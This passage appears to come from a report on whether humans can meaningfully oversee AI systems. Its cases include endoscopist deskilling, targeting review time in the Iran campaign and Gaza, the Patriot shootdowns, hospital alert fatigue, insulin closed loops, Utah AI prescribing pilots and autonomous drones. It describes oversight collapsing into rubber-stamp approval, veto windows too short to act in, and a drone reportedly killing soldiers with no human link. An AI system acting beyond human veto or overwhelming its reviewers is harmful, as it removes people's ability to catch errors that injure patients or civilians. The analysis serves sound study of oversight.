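The mix of patients also changed, with the share of men rising from 38.0 to 45.4 percent and more patients having sedation. Budzyń and colleagues point out that both changes would normally raise detection, which makes the fall more striking. But the median age dropped from 62 to 59, and the doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over, compared with 14.8 percent of younger ones. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before. However, they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, so the adjustment ignored age differences within each group.

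The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. The total workload may have risen by less than that, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the study counted only diagnostic examinations, so some of the additional ones probably replaced screening. The suspension also let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers did not record.

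Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Without it, nobody can tell whether the doctors searched less well or just faster. Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 percent, fell by 12.1 points. The five female endoscopists went from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. It seems more likely that a few doctors with high rates dropped back towards the average than that AI deskilled women more than men.

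Osmani also asked whether doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had just changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is closer to a change of habit. They suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes over a smaller distance when AI was helping them, which fits this explanation. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully can presumably start again faster than one who no longer recognises an adenoma, but until then either may miss adenomas when working without AI.

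In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. The debate still relies heavily on it. Sánchez's review of the clinical literature found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unassisted adenoma detection at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients examined from 2021 to 2023, half of them with AI. Endoscopists whose detection rate had been at least 25 percent before the AI was installed kept improving in examinations without it, and those with lower rates showed no significant change. Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, though, so ordinary learning could have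 hidden a loss caused by AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that AI may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In those data, doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas than those working with it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. If AI does distract endoscopists in this way, the adenoma detection rate is a poor measure of the skill that matters most, because a tiny adenoma counts as much as a large one.

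*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, comes closest to replicating the Polish study, which Mori also worked on. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced endoscopists, it was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards, with no significant differences.

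The Norwegian result makes a large and lasting loss unlikely, but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower after they had the AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. A 24 percent drop in the odds would lower the chance of finding a polyp by about five percentage points. These endoscopists also showed no measurable improvement while they had the AI. They may not have relied on it much, in which case they had little reason to lose skill.

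Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors still used it on some days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. The Japanese result counts against this explanation, because doctors at that centre also used AI in only some examinations, and their unaided detection did not decline. The timing still matters for hospitals. In a computer failure, doctors would have to work without AI they had used the day before, as in Poland, and an average over months of unaided work could hide a dip in the first few days.

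### Giving up sooner without AI

Randomised experiments can rule out changes in patients and workload as explanations for worse performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 online participants. In the largest, everyone worked through 11 fraction problems, and about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the answers ready. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants who had been given the AI solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the others. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76 percent of the questions correctly and skipped 8 percent, while the others answered 89 percent correctly and skipped 1 percent. An earlier fractions experiment found a wider gap, but its AI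 group may have retained more weak participants, because they could use the AI's answers to pass the entry threshold.

Most participants who had the AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final fraction problems. Those who mainly asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had the AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so existing differences between them, rather than the hints, may explain the gap.

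Solving fractions is very different from clinical work. The sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, the test followed immediately, and participants were paid the same whatever they answered. The group without AI had also just practised the same kind of problem, so some of the gap may be skill they gained rather than skill the AI group lost. The skipped questions are the most relevant result for oversight. A doctor used to instant answers might likewise abandon her own calculation when it becomes awkward, but that is an inference, and unlike the participants, she has a patient's safety to consider.

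### Never acquiring the skill

A trainee who has always worked with AI may never have learned to do the work without it. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) calls this "upskilling inhibition" and distinguishes it from deskilling, which is losing a skill one already had. Upskilling inhibition is harder to detect because the trainee has no earlier unaided performance to compare with. To detect it, researchers would have to train one group with AI and another without it, then test both on the same cases with the AI off.

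Researchers worry about AI's effect on trainees much more often than they measure it. The 22 papers in the systematic part of Natali and colleagues' review are mostly interview studies, reviews and opinion pieces. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that people who learn ultrasound only with AI may never learn to recognise its mistakes, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers.

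Some experiments suggest, by contrast, that AI can help learners build skill. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still did better than the comparison group when tested without the guidance. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a very small randomised study in which 12 radiology residents, split into three groups, learned to grade breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

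These tools supported teaching, whereas a tool on a busy ward mainly supplies answers. A trial by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, suggests that this difference matters. High-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it, but a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this harm.

The Norwegian trial also included seven less experienced endoscopists. Their detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent after the AI was removed. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the final rate was not clearly different from the initial one. They had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so little can be inferred from the result about people who learn with AI from the first day. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

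### Which skills people still need

Losing a skill is not always harmful. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to others, such as inspecting the bowel's blind spots or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. The Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else, so it cannot show that reallocation took place.

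Doctors need different skills when an AI system is offline than when it gives bad advice. If a cyber-attack takes the system offline, they know it is unavailable, but they have to do the whole task themselves, at close to normal speed, for every patient who cannot wait. Judging a recommendation can take less skill, because it may be enough to see that the answer is implausible, but doctors get no warning of when they will need that skill. A doctor may also need both skills for the same decision, because correctly rejecting a dose does the patient little good if she can no longer work out the right one.

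### What this may mean for military staff

We can only infer how far these findings apply to targeting analysts, air-defence crews and commanders. Aviation is a closer comparison than medicine, and Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a simulation in which, under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the person in the pilot's role decided whether to release the weapon. People responded faster to a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. The experiment supports leaving the release decision to the pilot, but it measured performance during the task, not how much skill people keep after months of relying on a computer.

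Bainbridge argues that people need feedback to keep their knowledge, which gives some reason to expect skills to fade faster in targeting than in colonoscopy. An endoscopist removes a growth and learns from the laboratory what it was. The officer with the house on his screen may never find out who was inside. An air-defence crew can go years without a real engagement, so it depends on exercises for nearly all its practice, with or without automation. Some crews may never have had the skill. Cummings, for example, describes Patriot operators as lacking training for so complex a system.

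The effect may reach commanders later than analysts. An officer who once compared sources by hand knows to ask how old the phone data are. If junior analysts mostly confirm what a system recommends, some of them will eventually command units and approve strikes without ever having assembled the evidence for a target. Even a three-year study would be too short to detect that change.

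## Having enough time to review

An analyst who has kept the skill to judge a target still needs time to use it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why military decision-makers run short of time. The shortage is inherent when the threat sets the deadline, as with a nuclear missile that typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. It is induced when commanders expect their staff to keep pace with the software.

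An armed force can relieve an induced shortage of review time by slowing down or adding reviewers. If the shortage is inherent, the force can only prepare, for example by training its crews and deciding beforehand what a system may fire at.

Many operations involve both kinds of time shortage. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites White House figures that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including about 1,450 that were part of Iran's industrial base. A mobile missile launcher may be gone within the hour, but a factory stays in place, so the attacker usually decides how long to spend checking it. Commanders can also have good military reasons to strike fixed targets quickly. US officials said one reason in Iran was to stop Iranian forces from recovering between attacks.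 An induced shortage may therefore be justified, but commanders can still reconsider it.

Some military planners hope that AI will relieve the inherent kind of time shortage by detecting a nuclear launch sooner, which would give leaders longer to decide how to respond. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this, because someone then has to check the warning. If the added checking takes longer than the time saved in detection, leaders have less time to decide than before. They expect checking to be slow because a system's average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular warning is right, and because it is hard to find out how the system reached its answer. AI can also make mistakes that a human observer never would. They don't measure the time saved or added, so their argument shows only that the gain could disappear. But they are right to insist on the check, because no country has yet been attacked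 with nuclear missiles, so every warning of such an attack has been false.

### How many reviewers a given pace requires

The number of people needed to review a stream of decisions follows from a simple formula:

reviewers needed = decisions per hour × hours per review

American and Israeli forces reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran campaign, an average of about 21 an hour, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). If one person took an hour to check each target, about 21 people would have to be checking targets at all times, which would require about 42 people working 12-hour shifts.

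The pace of strikes varied. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The table applies the formula to three periods and three check lengths.

| Period | Targets per hour | Reviewers for a 5-minute check | Reviewers for a 1-hour check | Reviewers for an 8-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 42 | 3.5 | 42 | 333 |
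| First four days | 21 | 1.7 | 21 | 167 |
| First 38 days | 14 | 1.2 | 14 | 114 |

These are illustrations, because the real review process is not public. Planners may have vetted many of the targets in the months or years before the war, which would spread the work over a much longer period. But vetting goes out of date, as it did for a school in Minab that a missile struck on the first day, so even a target vetted earlier needs a fresh check shortly before the attack.

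The figures in the table are small for an organisation the size of the US military. Its main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, has over 50,000 users, according to congressional testimony by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). A high number of strikes therefore doesn't prove that nobody had time to check them. The bottleneck is more likely to be people an armed force can't easily add more of, such as lawyers, regional specialists and senior commanders. A single commander approving every strike without sleeping would have had less than three minutes for each over the first four days, and less than a minute and a half on the first day.

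Counting only struck targets also understates the reviewers' work, because it leaves out the recommendations they reject. If they reject one recommendation in five, 2,000 strikes require 2,500 reviews, or 26 an hour. Careful reviewers who reject more will need more colleagues to maintain the same number of strikes.

With a fixed number of reviewers, the time available for each review is the number of reviewers divided by the number of decisions per hour. Five reviewers facing 21 recommendations an hour have about 14 minutes for each. If new software doubles the recommendations and the staff stays the same, they have about seven, even if nobody orders shorter checks. The reviewers could let a queue build up instead, but a commander will notice a queue much sooner than superficial checks.

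The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Völkerrechtsblog explains that what is feasible depends partly on the time available. A shortage of time is a much weaker excuse for a headquarters that caused it by setting itself a daily number of strikes than for an air-defence crew facing an incoming missile.

### What Maven does and what officials say about review

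Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield. According to Klare, commanders can then list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The software also identifies the unit best placed to attack a target and proposes a route and munitions. The commander selects an option by clicking on the screen. After the strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

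A person can intervene at several points, including when a military AI system proposes the target, the weapon and the next list of targets. But each proposal builds on the earlier ones, so an officer who checks only the final strike package may find the plan sensible and not notice that it would attack the wrong building.

Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the Pentagon's AI tools had cut the time to synchronise targeting in the region "from weeks to hours". The two figures presumably describe different parts of the process. He did not explain how much of either reduction came from faster computing and how much from shorter human review.

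Officials have said clearly that a person decides, but they have been much less clear about how that person does it. President Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, as Good Morning America (2026) reported. Stanley described Maven's tools as amplifying human judgment. Klare writes more cautiously that officers "supposedly" review every target before anyone orders a strike. To judge whether this review could catch errors, an outsider would need to know how many people do it, how long they spend on each target and how many recommendations they reject.

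Faster software could leave more time for review. If Maven assembles in a minute what used to take an analyst a day, the analyst could spend an hour looking for reasons not to strike and still finish sooner than before. Armed forces can also use the saved time for more strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

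Some of the work that AI removes also served as a check. Stanley recalled analysts who spent 16-hour days watching drone video, a tedious job in which tired people surely missed a lot. But an analyst who had watched a house for a week might also know that children left it every morning. Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that AI is reducing "tens of thousands of hours" of human work to seconds and minutes. A reviewer who sees only the result has to learn some of what the analyst would have known before judging it, and that takes time that the old process already included.

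There is little evidence on whether the change has protected civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia reduced harm, and reports that civilian harm rose when the technology arrived. AI may not have caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons.

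Witnesses warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI is playing a larger part in identifying and recommending targets and is reducing the time available to intervene. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses' concern extended beyond weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Software that leaves the final act to a person can create the same problem if it sets the pace at which that person has to act.

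### The claims about Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed public claims about very short reviews concern Israel's war in Gaza. They come from investigations that +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published in 2023 and 2024, relying heavily on anonymous Israeli sources. According to the reports, a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") recommended buildings to bomb, and another called Lavender marked people as suspected militants.

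Amoroso and colleagues summarise sources as saying that automation increased the production of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory, with no time to examine a target in depth, and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. A source on Lavender said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

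A hundred targets a day is about four an hour, so about four people on duty at all times could spend an hour on each. If the claims are accurate, the shortage of review time came at least partly from how commanders ran the unit. An hour may still have been far too little. When the unit produced 50 targets a year, it could spend days on each one.

According to the same investigation, Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none. The reported 20-second check to confirm that the target was male could have caught these errors only when the person was a woman. More time would not have helped reviewers catch a wrongly marked man if they used it only to confirm his sex.

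The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) refers to the organisation's documentation of automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. This supports the claim that Israel uses such tools, but cannot show how long analysts spent on each target. Records of individual reviews could show this, but they are not public.

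Amoroso and colleagues suggest why a hurried reviewer would tend to agree with the software. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slower, analytical thinking. Under time pressure, people tend to accept their first intuitive answer and give too little weight to information that is not in front of them. A recommended target is on the screen, but a reason to reject it may be in a file that the reviewer would have to find. This is a plausible application of general findings, but Amoroso and colleagues do not report any experiment on targeting staff.

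### The veto window and the Patriot shootdowns

Under supervised autonomy, a person can intervene only if they can notice the problem, judge it and act within the veto window. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that this kind of oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions", partly because decision windows are so short. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support part of that argument, but the short window was only one of the problems in those cases.

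On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission, killing both crew. In findings published in 2004, a British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry said the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply, so they fired in self-defence.

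The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Cummings gives a much shorter figure of ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, perhaps because she was counting only the time after the computer had settled on one, while the board was counting the whole decision. Either way, the crew did not have time to phone around and ask who was flying nearby. Their battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

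The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so a longer wait would probably have saved it. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. Waiting also meant risking their lives if the symbol was correct. The board traced the false classification partly to criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. People had chosen those criteria long before the crew's one minute to decide, when there was plenty of time to reconsider them.

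The second fatal shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, recounts it in *Army of None* (2018). Patriot computers displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the launchers made ready to prepare for an engagement, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. The interceptors then locked on to the F/A-18.

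In this account, the crew did not know that making the launchers ready would start the attack. They found out only when the attack began, so they had effectively no time to veto it. Twice as much warning of the supposed missile would not have helped unless they had also understood which mode the system was in. In the Tornado case, a person did decide to fire, but prior approval failed because that person had about a minute to decide, was shown a wrong symbol and had no independent way to check it.

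The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 task force report. It found the same two causes as Horowitz and Kahn: poor identification of friendly aircraft and a habit of relying on the automation. It also found that crews lacked a shared picture of the airspace, and recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

The task force also pointed out that the war was very different from the one the Patriot was designed for. The system was meant to cope with heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew some 41,000 aircraft sorties. With that many flights, a system that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would still produce about four false missiles, compared with nine real ones. Crews that always trusted the screen would then fire on a friendly aircraft in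 almost a third of their engagements.

This problem is hard to fix because a crew that waits for confirmation will sometimes wait too long, and a missile that gets through may kill far more than two people. There is inherently little time to deliberate during an engagement, so much of the useful human judgment has to come earlier, when people decide which mode to put the system in and how broadly to define a threat.

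### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies, duplicate prescriptions and dangerous combinations of drugs, and bedside monitors sound alarms when a patient's heartbeat or breathing looks abnormal. Each one needs a brief review. When there are too many and most don't matter, staff start dismissing them without properly considering them, a problem researchers call alert fatigue.

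In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) counted every alarm in five intensive-care units at one American hospital for 31 days. The monitors for 461 patients generated more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but about 380,000 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89 percent were false.

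The workload formula also applies here. A nurse looking after two such beds would hear about 16 alarms an hour, or one every four minutes. If each took a minute to investigate, she would spend more than a quarter of her shift on alarms. She would probably learn to investigate fewer of them, which would often be reasonable given how many are false, but she might then be slow to respond to a real one.

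Doctors also dismiss many prescription warnings. The review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts, which had appeared on roughly 8 percent of two million medication orders. Doctors overrode 53 percent of the alerts.

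A high override rate does not by itself show that doctors are careless. Nanji and colleagues reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half appropriate, for example because the patient had already taken the drug safely. If the sample was typical, doctors should have heeded nearly 39,000 of the alerts they overrode.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) investigated what causes alert fatigue. Among 112 primary-care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder in the same patient encounter, and it also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. They found no evidence that a heavier overall workload had the same effect. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may differ from those who trigger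 few, but it suggests that reducing uninformative alerts could help even on a ward that cannot hire more staff.

Alert fatigue makes additional warnings less effective at protecting people from wrong AI recommendations. In the invented blood thinner case, the software could display a message whenever a patient's recorded weight had changed sharply since the last visit. The doctor needs that information, but if the previous fourteen messages that night were about trivial drug interactions, she may close this one before reading the weight.

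AI recommendations give clinicians more to review. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an analysis in the BMJ, notes that American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. It argues that this recommendation rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians already working at the limits of their time and attention can also reliably detect and correct the errors of complex AI systems. It concludes that patients cannot rely on such review as a failsafe.

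Experiments in which physicians catch bad advice often remove the other demands on a physician's time, so they do not show whether physicians would catch it in practice. The intensive-care physicians in Festor and colleagues' simulation, for example, had no time pressure. On a real ward, they might have been answering a call about another patient when the recommendation appeared.

Disagreeing with a system can also take much longer than agreeing with it. In Toro-Tobon's example, an endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, she has to document her decision, justify not taking a biopsy and reassure the patient. Suppose this takes ten minutes, while ordering the biopsy takes one. If the tool wrongly flags six patients in a day, overriding it every time would take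 her an hour and ordering six unnecessary biopsies would take six minutes, and her clinic may not have scheduled time for either.

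## Having a working means to stop or reverse the action

To stop an automated action, a person needs a control within reach and a link that carries the command to the machine. The machine then has to respond as the person expects. In 2003, a Patriot crew made its launchers ready, and the system unexpectedly fired as soon as they did. The machine also needs a safe state to fall back to. Hospital staff can delay a blood thinner for an hour with little risk, but they can't switch off a ventilator unless someone pumps air into the patient's lungs by hand.

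Stopping a system prevents only the actions it has not yet taken. If the doctor in the invented case reaches the nurse before the injection, the patient does not receive the overdose. If the doctor calls ten minutes later, the first dose is already in the patient's body. She can still cancel the morning dose, watch for bleeding and perhaps give a drug that partly reverses the effect.

### One dose of automated insulin

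People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose), so they have to take it as a drug. Many now use a closed-loop system, which measures glucose and adjusts the insulin to match. A sensor under the skin takes a reading, typically every five minutes, and sends it by radio to a pump or phone. Software there predicts glucose levels and calculates a dose, which the pump delivers through a thin tube under the skin. At that rate, the software makes 288 dosing decisions a day, too many for anyone to approve one by one, so users supervise the system instead. In most systems they still enter their meals, and they can suspend delivery at any time.

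An alarm sounds when glucose is low, the sensor signal drops out or something blocks the tube. If the readings stop for long enough, the system returns to manual mode, in which the pump delivers insulin at a preset background rate and the user works out any extra doses herself. This is a reasonable safe state as long as the preset rate still suits her and she remembers how to calculate the doses.

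The arrangement works well for most users. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) followed 168 people for six months. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent for those with a closed-loop system and stayed at 59 percent for the comparison group.

Suppose the sensor reads 220 milligrams per decilitre when the true value is 120, also the system's target. If one unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose by 50, the software will order two units to remove an excess of 100 that does not exist. Half an hour later she pricks her finger, sees the mistake and stops the pump.

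Injected insulin goes on working for hours. As a rough model, its remaining effect falls in a straight line over four hours:

insulin still to act = dose × (1 − hours since the dose ÷ 4)

After half an hour, 1.75 of the two units have yet to act, enough to lower her glucose by another 88. Other things being equal, it would end up near 20, which can kill. (Doctors consider anything below 70 low.) The real curve is worse for her at this point because insulin acts slowly at first, so even more of the dose remains. Pressing the stop button prevents a third unit from entering her body. It also cuts off the background insulin, which lets her glucose rise again, but too slowly to help. She has to eat sugar to counteract the two units already in her body.

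### Prescriptions that a physician reviews afterwards

Utah is testing how much of a physician's review can come after an AI system has acted. The state can waive some rules for companies that try out new technology, and it did so for several prescribing pilots in 2026. Nolla Health's system, which started in early October, issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can choose only among preapproved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne.

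A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily, after the fact. From then on, physicians check a sample once a week.

Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions, 40 of them wrong, that a physician recognises every wrong one she sees, and that the weekly sample covers a tenth of all prescriptions. (Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations before the pilot, although a disagreement is not always an error.)

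| Review | Wrong prescriptions the physician sees | What she can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before sending | 40 | The prescription itself |
| Daily, after sending | 40 | The rest of the treatment, from about a day later |
| Weekly, one in ten | About 4 | The rest of the treatment for those 4 patients |

The other 36 patients in the last row are protected only if they notice a problem themselves. The sample mainly protects later patients, because it can reveal a fault in the system, which the company can then repair. If a share e of prescriptions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For a sample of 100, that chance is 98 percent if one prescription in 25 is wrong but only about 10 percent if one in 1,000 is wrong, so a rare and serious error could go unseen for months.

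Late review is easier to defend for acne creams than for most drugs, since a patient whose skin becomes irritated can usually stop using the cream. The pilot's limits on what the system may prescribe therefore provide much of the protection that prior approval would otherwise provide. Nolla had apparently published no results from the pilot by early December 2026.

An older pilot in Utah covers more serious medicines. Since January, people there have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure and diabetes, through a company called Doctronic. A chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the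 renewals are sent and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). After that, the system involves a clinician only when its own rules require it.

Those rules can respond only to information the system has. Some medicines on the list are safe only with regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine who found no evidence in the public materials that the system can access the results. If it cannot, a patient whose kidneys are failing could get a routine renewal with no clinician alerted.

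The first substantial data appeared on 22 October, when the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If the physicians reviewed no more than 600 renewals, that is over 2 percent. At that rate, in the stage where physicians review renewals only after they are sent, more than 20 such renewals in each group of medicines would go out before a physician saw them.

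Doctronic says that its system agrees with human doctors 97 percent of the time and has caused no adverse events. The reported lack of adverse events is weak evidence that the system would be safe alone, because physicians were checking renewals before they went out. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That review may continue for some time. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to complete at least 250 refills in each of nine drug classes, or 2,250 in all, to leave the first stage.

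When nobody can reverse a harm, the patient may still be able to claim compensation. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's contract with Nolla, forbids the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical harm. Researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic say that Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, though the company carries malpractice insurance.

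### Why jamming moves target selection on board

A physician in Utah can at least phone the patient after a bad prescription, but a drone operator who loses the radio link has no way to send commands to the drone.

Pilots fly most small attack drones by radio, watching video from the drone and sending it steering commands. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. Hills and buildings can also block them as the drone descends. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last two kilometres in 72 seconds. If the link fails at the start of that stretch, the pilot can't watch the video or steer during the 72 seconds when a person beside the target would be easiest to see.

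Drone makers have moved the pilot's tasks to onboard software one at a time, because a drone that loses its link to the pilot is wasted. The software can keep the drone on course by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the terrain. It can also hold a target that the pilot has selected. Until recently, this was the only use of machine vision at scale, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. In the last step, the software selects the target itself. The drone then no longer needs a link, and without one it sends out no radio signals that could give it away.

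A drone that turns back when it loses contact leaves humans some control, but an army that faces constant jamming would lose most of its attacks that way. If the drone carries on instead, the defenders' jamming prevents the attackers from calling off a mistaken attack, and people near the target may be harmed.

Drone makers can get around jamming without resorting to full autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio. The pilot keeps control to the end of the flight, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

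### What is known about Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

In June 2026 New Scientist published an account of drones that had killed without a human choosing the target, based on information from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. He said the attack took place in 2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut to destroy whatever they found there, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Kokhanovskyy said that there was "no connection to the drone at all", not even video, and that his company had not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

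Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* notes that the manufacturer made this claim about his own product at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal qualifies the claim with "if true". Without video, it is also harder to check. Someone else, such as the crew of a second drone, would have had to observe the deaths, and even they could not have seen why the software selected those two men. If the account is accurate, nobody could have called off the attack after launch, even if a soldier had tried to surrender.

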